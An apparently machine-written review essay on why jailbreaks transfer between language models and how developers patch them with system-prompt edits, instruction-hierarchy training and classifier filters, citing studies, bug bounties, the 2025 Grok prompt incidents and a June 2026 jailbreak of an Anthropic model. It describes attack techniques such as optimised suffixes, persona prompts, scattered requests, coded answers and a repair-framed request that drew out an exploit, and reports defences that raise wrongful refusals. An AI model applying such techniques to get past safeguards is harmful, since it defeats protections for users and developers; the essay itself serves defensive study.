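In the final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), Angell and colleagues report that jailbreaks transfer between models far more often when they give the model a persona than when they use a cipher. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. Part of the difference may be that some models can't read the ciphers.

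Optimised strings can exploit something shared too. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied this in four open models. They took the average representation of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, v, is called the refusal direction, because earlier research found that adding it to harmless prompts makes a model refuse them. If a is the representation of a harmful request and b is its representation with the string attached, the string's push away from refusal is

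a·v − b·v.

Strings transferred more often when they had a larger push or shifted the representation further at right angles to v. Requests that started out less aligned with v were easier to jailbreak. Strings made on Llama 3.2 1B, which had stronger safeguards, worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's strings did on Llama, perhaps because a string that overcomes strong resistance has a larger push than a weaker model requires.

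But each model has its own refusal direction. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks built directly in a model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others. GCG strings are input that anyone can send to any model, but GCG finds them using one model's internals, which may be why they transfer sometimes but not reliably.

Direct comparisons suggest that the search method matters as well as the form of the prompt. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports that the success rate of GCG strings fell from 58.6% to 5.55% on transfer to Llama 3.1. The rate for prompts from the paper's own method, which samples candidates instead of following one model's gradients, fell only from 71.6% to 44.4%. Prompts written by people failed every time on GPT-4o-mini, possibly because OpenAI had trained it against familiar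 patterns. In Meade and colleagues' tests, a program that writes readable jailbreaks also did poorly on the preference-optimised models. Prompts in ordinary language are more likely to transfer, but popular wording gives every developer the same examples to train against.

Some recent attacks transfer very well. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took web pages that had compromised a Qwen-based agent in at least two of three runs and tested them on agents built on two other model families. The pages compromised those agents more than 80% of the time, whichever defence was in place. Choosing pages that had worked repeatedly probably helped, in line with Angell and colleagues' finding about strength. But about three quarters or more of all the pages met that criterion, so these agents may also have been easy to compromise.

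Leading models are harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that campaigns of 50,000 attempts with disguised prompts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. TAP, the program that keeps revising its prompts, succeeded more often against both models. Both were relatively weak against requests framed around child safety, though Opus 4.8 was about twice as vulnerable overall as Fable 5. Both models come from one company, so their shared weaknesses are little evidence of transfer between developers.

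### From transfer to surviving an update

A jailbreak that works on models from several companies seems likely to survive an update to any one of them, because two versions of a model often resemble each other more than they resemble a rival's model, especially when the developer has continued training the old weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the internal representations of Llama 2 7B could be used to predict, with around 75% accuracy or better, which jailbreaks would also work on a further-trained version. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but the paper doesn't systematically measure the rate.

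This reasoning can fail because an update may include a patch for that very jailbreak, which the rival's model probably lacks. The diary request works on both publishers' assistants, but it may not get past a filter trained on diary requests. Angell and colleagues' measure wouldn't reveal such a patch, because two versions could group all 10,000 harmless prompts identically and differ only in how they respond to the patched jailbreak.

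Small changes to a model can have large effects. *Snare* (2026) added a small set of trained numbers to several models, after which strings made on the original models almost never worked on the altered ones, and vice versa. The addition was designed to defeat string searches, so an ordinary update might have much less effect. A small change can also make a model less safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) deliberately built models that passed safety tests but failed them after a single training step on harmless data. Unmodified models stayed stable in the same experiment, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible.

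An update can also change how often a model answers adversarial prompts. In the study of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of these prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. TAP succeeded 8.75% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 5.02% on Fable 5. Adjusting for the difference in answer rates brought the success rates closer, to 12.1% and 9.7%.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether jailbreaks survive a change of model generation. In three runs on each of four generations of Google's Gemma, a program repeatedly altered and combined jailbreaks, keeping the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra then sent the resulting prompts unchanged to the other generations. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the prompts drew harmful answers from the generation they were made on, but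 only 1.4% to 7.9% did so from the others. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation, yet only 2.4% of the prompts made on it worked on Gemma 4.

On the newest models, replayed jailbreaks seem to have given attackers no advantage over plain requests. Plain requests succeeded 11.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4, while jailbreaks replayed from other generations succeeded 4.5–6.7% and 1.4–2.8% of the time, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different mixes of requests.

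The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that standard, 44–46% of replayed prompts worked on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. Most of those answers were harmless, so the old measure overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

The new figures may understate survival somewhat because, as with 0DIN's catalogue, the prompts were chosen for having done well on an earlier target. The judge's labels are also uncertain, since a larger judge agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels it checked. The generations differ in size and design far more than two routine updates would, and Mitra doesn't know which attacks, if any, Google had patched.

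Even so, the low survival rate between generations of one model family is a reason not to assume that a jailbreak will outlast an update. Neither Mitra's experiment nor the replays on commercial models compared jailbreaks that transfer to rival companies' models with those that don't. A developer could make that comparison by trying 100 jailbreaks on a rival's model before patching its own. Suppose 50 of them transfer. If ten of those 50 still worked after the patch, compared with two of the other 50, transfer would be a useful warning that a patch needs more testing. If both groups survived equally often, transfer wouldn't help predict how long the patch will last.

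## Fixing a jailbreak by editing the system prompt

When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, the quickest fix is usually to add a few sentences to the system prompt. The new instructions apply from the next message and require no training or new filter. A company that builds its service on someone else's model can do this too, even though it can't change the weights. The added text also requires little extra computation. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a short defensive prompt raised the average number of tokens per question on Llama 3.1 8B from 298 to 321, and the response time from 13.6 to 14.7 seconds.

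Sentences added to the system prompt are only more input to the model. They usually make a refusal more likely, but the user's words can counteract this.

### What a defensive prompt does inside the model

A defensive prompt might help a model recognise harmful requests, or it might just make the model more likely to refuse requests in general. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations on eight small open models. They wrote 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones using the same verbs (for example, how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera). They compared the models' internal representations of these questions with and without three safety prompts.

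The models already separated harmful and harmless questions well without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably sharpen the distinction. The prompts moved both groups in a direction in which refusals were more common. Llama 2's chat model complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so Meta's official one couldn't reduce compliance any further, but it raised the share of harmless questions that the model refused from 4% to 21%.

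### Training models to put the system prompt first

Developers have tried to make models follow system prompts more strictly by training them to rank instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user instruction meant to override a higher-ranking safety instruction.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions agreed. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across different messages and trained the model to answer as it would the whole request. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

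The training data contained no jailbreaks, yet resistance to them rose by more than 30%. It's hard to credit this gain to the message ranking, because the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. The model may instead have become more likely to refuse any text that looks like an attack, since it also refused more harmless requests that contained such text. Describing the ranking in the system prompt without training the model on it worked much less well.

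OpenAI has long since replaced that model, and training models to rank instructions is now standard. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the ranking brittle, citing tests of commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

The largest recent test is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). It tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, running each scenario five times. On average, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time. They followed rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time.

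The researchers also varied how firmly the prompt stated the rule. The second version added, among other things, an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also specified exactly how the model should refuse. The table gives the percentage of cases a model passed when the user openly asked it to break the rule.

| Model | Plain rule | Firmer rule | Firmer rule and scripted refusal |
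|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8 | 96.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

A firmer rule helped most of the models that had room to improve. The lower scores in the last column don't necessarily mean that models broke the rule more often, because a model also failed if it followed the rule but refused in its own words.

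Most of these rules were harmless, such as a ban on a particular word, because the researchers wanted to separate obedience from the effects of safety training. Models may follow a patch against a jailbreak more reliably, since safety training also discourages the behavior it forbids. But real attackers try harder than the users in these scenarios, and they rarely ask a model outright to break its rules. In one indirect request, a reader asks for a page from the murderer's diary without mentioning the rule against naming him. Average compliance with the rules was slightly lower for indirect requests than for open ones (83.1% against 85.8%), but for Grok 4.20 it fell from 96.3% to 86.3%.

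Developers who check a prompt fix with an AI judge should also check the judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when the system prompt and the user conflict, judges often choose the answer that obeys the user. On examples from a 2025 benchmark of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Such a judge could rate an answer that violates the patched prompt above one that follows it.

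### How much defensive prompts help

The self-reminder, an early defensive prompt, places the user's message between two reminders to be responsible and avoid harmful content. Xie, Yi and colleagues tested it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), using 58 jailbreaks from a public website and combining each with ten harmful requests. All but one of the jailbreaks asked the model to play a character exempt from the usual rules.

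The attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on GPT-3.5, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, whose developers hadn't emphasised safety in training, it fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. This fits Zheng and colleagues' account, since pushing a model towards refusal has little effect if it seldom refuses.

The reminder did less against other kinds of attack. Xie and colleagues also tried to make GPT-3.5 reveal people's email addresses. With a simple jailbreak, the reminder cut the success rate from 62.6% to 21.0% for addresses at one company. With a multi-step attack that included a fake message in which the model agreed to play along, the rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) found that the reminder helped less against requests reworded by a program into ordinary language than against jailbreaks written by people.

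In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) had a computer search for the best defensive text, in effect using the GCG attack's method for defense. Their program adds a string of tokens to the end of the user's message, then alternates between finding the jailbreak that works best against the current string and swapping tokens in the string to make a refusal more likely. On a standard benchmark, the finished string cut the attack success rate to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues reported only a minor effect on harmless prompts.

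Zheng and colleagues optimised a prompt to push harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 10.3% with Meta's safety prompt to 1.4% with the optimised one. But the optimised prompt is a list of numbers fed directly into the model, so an operator who can send only text can't use it.

These results come from models that developers have replaced. In September 2026, Mia and colleagues published a retest of several defences on newer small models. The table shows four defences that add text to the prompt. The first column gives the percentage of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over nine kinds of attack. The second gives the percentage for the most successful kind. The last two give the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model refused.

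| Added text | Average attack | Best attack | Wrongful refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrongful refusals, Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 76 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Examples of refusals | 20.2 | 66 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Instruction to put safety first | 6.2 | 14 | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Self-reminder | 6.4 | 20 | 22.0 | 4.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues' optimised string | 10.0 | 64 | 57.2 | 16.0 |

The self-reminder still worked fairly well against attacks its designers hadn't tested, but it nearly tripled wrongful refusals on Llama. The optimised string cut the success rate of five of the nine attacks to zero or kept it there, but it barely reduced the success of AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks. It also made Llama refuse more than half of the harmless questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues reported only a minor effect. The retest may have used the method differently. Answers with the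 string took about 150 seconds, eleven times as long as without it, though a ready-made string should add almost no time.

Mia and colleagues also tested the self-reminder on an AI agent that can plan and use tools. The reminder did not change the success rate of an attack that splits a harmful task into steps, which stayed at 11.5%. With the reminder, 89% of the agent's plans were unsafe, compared with 91% without it.

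Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested the self-reminder on harmful questions without a jailbreak. The reminder cut the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 7.5% to 3.0%. It made almost no difference on Mistral 7B, and the share rose by 2 to 3.5 percentage points on the DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen models. With only about 200 questions, chance could explain those increases, but there was no sign that the reminder helped these models. Qwen2 7B also refused fewer harmless questions with the reminder (2.4%, down from 8.0%), so the reminder seems to have made this model more willing to answer in general.

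Llama was the only model that clearly became safer, but its accuracy fell from 81% to 48% on school mathematics problems and from 31% to 9% on law questions. Xie and colleagues had found almost no such loss on GPT-3.5, where the largest drop among twelve ordinary tasks was about four points. An operator therefore can't rely on another model's results to predict either the gain in safety or the loss on other tasks.

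### When an edit causes the failure: Grok in 2025

The speed of a prompt edit is also a risk, because a bad edit reaches every user just as fast. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, said an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

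It happened again on 14 May. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who hadn't asked about it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the edit had got round the company's review process.

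xAI responded by promising stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that they told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", and that few other major AI companies had made their prompts public. That didn't end the trouble. Later in 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses.

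These were failures of behaviour more than jailbreaks, since no user had to trick Grok. But an employee who can add a sentence to the system prompt without review can also delete one that blocks a jailbreak. That deletion would be harder to notice than Grok's strange posts, which thousands of people saw, because its effect shows only when someone tries the jailbreak again. Publishing the prompt makes the deletion easier for outside testers to spot than having to guess what changed.

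### How a prompt fix stops working

Even if nobody tampers with a prompt fix, it protects only the service whose prompt contains it. A sentence that xAI adds to the prompt of its Grok bot on X doesn't protect a company that uses the same model with its own instructions. Experiments with and without a defensive prompt measure how much protection other services miss. In Xie and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5, jailbreaks succeeded 67% of the time without the self-reminder and 19% with it. These experiments don't measure how many operators copy a fix once they hear of it.

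A long conversation may also weaken the fix, because the forbidden request may come thousands of words after the system prompt's rule against it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that this distance makes failures harder to study. McCauley and colleagues gave each model only one user message per scenario, so their 84.6% figure doesn't cover long conversations. Xie and colleagues' multi-step attack is more relevant, but it combined extra messages with a fake agreement, so the effect of length can't be separated out. Repeating the reminder around every message, as the self-reminder does, might help, but none of these studies tested that.

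The effect of changing the model is much better documented. Zheng and colleagues put the same short safety prompt in front of two versions of Mistral's 7B model. It cut the share of harmful questions answered from 65% to 55% on the older version and from 27% to 3% on the newer one. The prompt also worked better on the newer of two OpenChat versions, with a similar gap. An operator who had tested the prompt on only one version of either model would have badly misjudged its effect on the other version.

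The effect of editing the system prompt can differ even more between models from different companies. McCauley and colleagues also measured how often models resisted prompt injections in tool results. Without a warning in the system prompt, Grok 4.20 resisted 31.0% of them and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted 31.6%. With a detailed warning, Grok resisted 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

None of these experiments tests whether a prompt fix for a particular jailbreak still works after a model update. An operator could easily test this by sending the jailbreak a few hundred times to the old and new models, with and without the sentences added to the system prompt. If the jailbreak fails on the new model either way, the operator can't tell whether the sentences still work. If it succeeds either way, they have stopped working, even though their wording is the same.

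## Fixing a jailbreak with filters

A filter can stop a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has caused the model to produce it, whereas a system prompt can only make a refusal more likely. Developers can also retrain a filter far more often than a large model, which makes filters a convenient place for patches. But a filter is also a trained model that takes text as input, so attackers can try to get harmful text past it too.

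### How a filter learns a written policy

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trains its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe four steps:

1. People write a policy, the "constitution", in plain language. It lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. In the policy on chemical weapons, getting hold of restricted chemicals is on the first list and high-school chemistry is on the second.
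2. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover every item on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Programs translate and reword these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The developer trains two filters on the results, mixed with ordinary harmless messages. One filter reads the user's prompt and the other reads the model's answer.

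With this method, a developer doesn't have to wait for examples from real attackers. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the lists and repeat the other steps. Without the list of allowed content, a filter could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as dangerous.

The filter on answers has to judge text that the model hasn't finished writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. One high estimate is enough to end the answer, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far. If s_t is the estimate after token t, the score used in training is

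(1 − w)·s_t + w·max(s_1, …, s_t),

where w rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start, the filter learns from every token, which keeps training stable. By the end, it is training under the same rule that will apply in use.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the publisher of detective novels has a filter that scores each message from 0 to 1. A request for the murderer's diary gets 0.9, and a question about who inherits the house gets 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the inheritance question goes through, though it might be part of an attempt to work out the murderer's name. A threshold of 0.5 blocks it for everyone, including readers who have lost track of the plot. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attacks through but blocks more harmless requests, and only a better filter can reduce both errors.

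Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate for multi-turn conversations in one collection of real chats.

Even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block many more harmless messages than jailbreaks, because harmless messages are far more common. If 100 of a million daily messages are jailbreaks, a filter that catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless messages will stop 95 jailbreaks and about 3,800 harmless messages, or about 40 harmless messages for every jailbreak it stops.

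### How Anthropic's 2025 filters held up

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and 183 people actively took part. Anyone who got the model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

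The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none answered them all. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic judge, for example by getting the model to give very long answers, which scored points because of their length.

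One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the software around the filter. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this fault, so a patch needs testing in the complete service.

The prototype's bigger problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence about any filter that users would accept.

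For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed content and used a smaller, cheaper model as the filter. They tested it with jailbreaks written by programs, some of which used techniques absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% without filters to 4.4% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase that could be due to chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The researchers had used their collection of jailbreaks to choose the thresholds, so 4.4% may slightly understate the true rate.

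In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filtered Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got an answer to at least one question, in about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The same kind of filter stopped over 95% of automated attacks, but persistent people got past it within a week.

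The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have patched them as attacks succeeded.

Willison was disappointed that the bounty had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that got answers to only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. The chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

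That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could look for a different jailbreak for each step. The best participant in the bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions by combining several reports. Willison's objection is also stronger when a single answer can do serious harm.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in Anthropic's older filters. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text and have the model put them together. An attacker could also get the model to answer in coded language, which seems harmless when a filter checks only the answer. The researchers then built a filter that checks the answer together with the prompt.

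These disguises also make the model's answers worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Because the drop varies so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that lower the score less.

Reading the prompt and answer together made the filter use about 50% more compute, so the researchers added checks that need less. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing. The probe takes almost no compute to run. When its score is high enough, a full filter also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic. The combination works well partly because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

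The table compares four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Computing use is relative to the older filters.

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
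| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but the numbers are small. If it had been as weak as the older filters, testers would have expected 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models also differed between tests, and the later tests used different questions and rewards. The evidence that the final design costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure.

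Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions on either of the last two designs. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, with automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty had failed to attract the people who could break the filter, or had offered them too little money.

### Patching from a single example

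Anthropic trained these filters on a broad policy before anyone attacked them, whereas a patch usually starts from one attack that has already worked. In *Rapid Response*, Peng et al. (2024) tested whether a developer could use one example to block a whole family of jailbreaks. The six families they tested included encoded requests, conversations that escalate gradually, and prompts that contain many examples of harmful answers.

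1. **See one attack.** The researchers took one successful jailbreak from each family.
2. **Generate variants.** Another model summarised how the jailbreak worked and then wrote similar ones for other harmful requests, about 1,000 per family.
3. **Retrain the filter.** The researchers trained a filter on these variants and on harmless messages. They set the threshold to keep the original system's refusal rate.
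4. **Test it.** They tried new jailbreaks of the same form, then altered forms. If the filter had trained on one cipher, for instance, the altered form used a different code.

Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for jailbreaks of the same form and more than 15-fold for altered forms. If half of all attempts had worked before the patch, about 0.2% of those in the same form and about 3% of the altered ones would work afterwards.

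With a filter trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time in the two tests combined. Training on all the generated variants cut that rate to about 1.3%. In the detective novel example, the publisher trained its first filter only on diary requests. Under this method, a model would have written the letter, interview and translation versions before any reader thought of them.

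Peng and colleagues also had a model write text patterns to block, much like a list of forbidden phrases but more elaborate. The patterns worked well against jailbreaks of the same form but much less well against altered ones.

The altered jailbreaks still belonged to the six families that the filter had seen, so the 15-fold figure doesn't apply to new families. The researchers also chose the alterations without searching for ones that would beat the patched filter. The models that the filter protected are now old. Later work has tested the harder case of a family that a filter has never seen.

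### How filters age

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month and ran it, unchanged, on the rest in date order. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months as people moved on to different jailbreaks.

The researchers then retrained the filter every week, adding its own labels for that week's messages (jailbreak or harmless) to the training data as if they were correct. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless messages, this cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, and using labels from people instead did no better.

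This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week the filter could still detect most of the new ones, and retraining on them helped it detect the next week's. The method also needed enough human labels at the start. With one week of labels instead of a month, the self-trained filter caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than one the researchers never retrained (97.5% against 98.0%, at a 1% false alarm rate).

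The data probably make the task look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers paired with different harmful questions and sampled according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. A filter retrained every week would therefore often be tested on templates that were already in its training data.

The filter did badly against unfamiliar families of attacks. The researchers tested it on strings made by GCG, the program that swaps tokens using a model's weights, and on prompts from AutoDAN. Among attacks that drew harmful answers, it caught only 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. Weekly retraining can't solve this on its own, because a filter that misclassifies a new attack as harmless will then train on that error.

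To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. It acts too late to stop the first harmful answer, but a developer could use the jailbreaks it finds to retrain the ordinary filter.

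### Old attacks against filtered models

Filters can do well against published jailbreaks because most of them target only the model. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten attack methods on seven models together with six filters. An attack got past a filter only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. Nearly every method was reliably detected by at least one filter. Success rates on models without filters therefore probably overstate how often the same attacks would succeed on a filtered service.

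Some filters did this by flagging far too much. The researchers also sent 417 plain harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics, such as a request to describe how bomb technology has changed over the decades. The table gives the percentage of each that the filters flagged.

| Filter | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model) | 99 | 14 |
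| GradSafe | 97 | 12 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 96 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77 | 5 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 |

PromptGuard flagged every request, including the harmless ones, so its perfect score against harmful requests doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. Its threshold may partly explain this. When Piet and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1% of their harmless messages, PromptGuard still caught 87% of their jailbreaks. Their harmless messages were also easier to classify, because they came from ordinary chats and weren't written to resemble harmful requests.

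Llama Guard was much weaker against some jailbreaks, though it looks like the best compromise in the table. In PAIR attacks on GPT-4o, where another AI model rewrites prompts to jailbreak it, Llama Guard missed both prompt and answer in 48% of cases. The o3 model missed both in only 4%, but took more than 250 times as long per case. These figures include attacks that GPT-4o refused, so they aren't attack success rates.

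Attackers who take the filters into account succeed much more often. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a set of filters and tested it on one collection of very harmful requests. Standard attacks had a 0% success rate, but an attack designed for filtered systems succeeded on 71% of the requests.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

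Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. They essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and Fortune (2026) reported that the key instruction was three words long. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request for repairs can reveal much the same information as a request for vulnerabilities.

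On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that it had 90 minutes to do so.

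Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what the jailbreak had unlocked. In a later article, Fortune (2026) reported that officials believed it gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit.

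These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because someone could use it on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that the other models would miss. To settle that, testers would have to try the technique on such code and compare the results with what Mythos 5 finds there.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She agreed that the bypass was easy, but thought Fable 5's value to people defending software outweighed the risk. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all releases of leading models.

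The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases" but would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It added that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

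### What "over 99%" counts

Anthropic didn't say how many cases it had tested or how they differed from one another. Poireault, who reported on the model's return, repeated the figure without those details.

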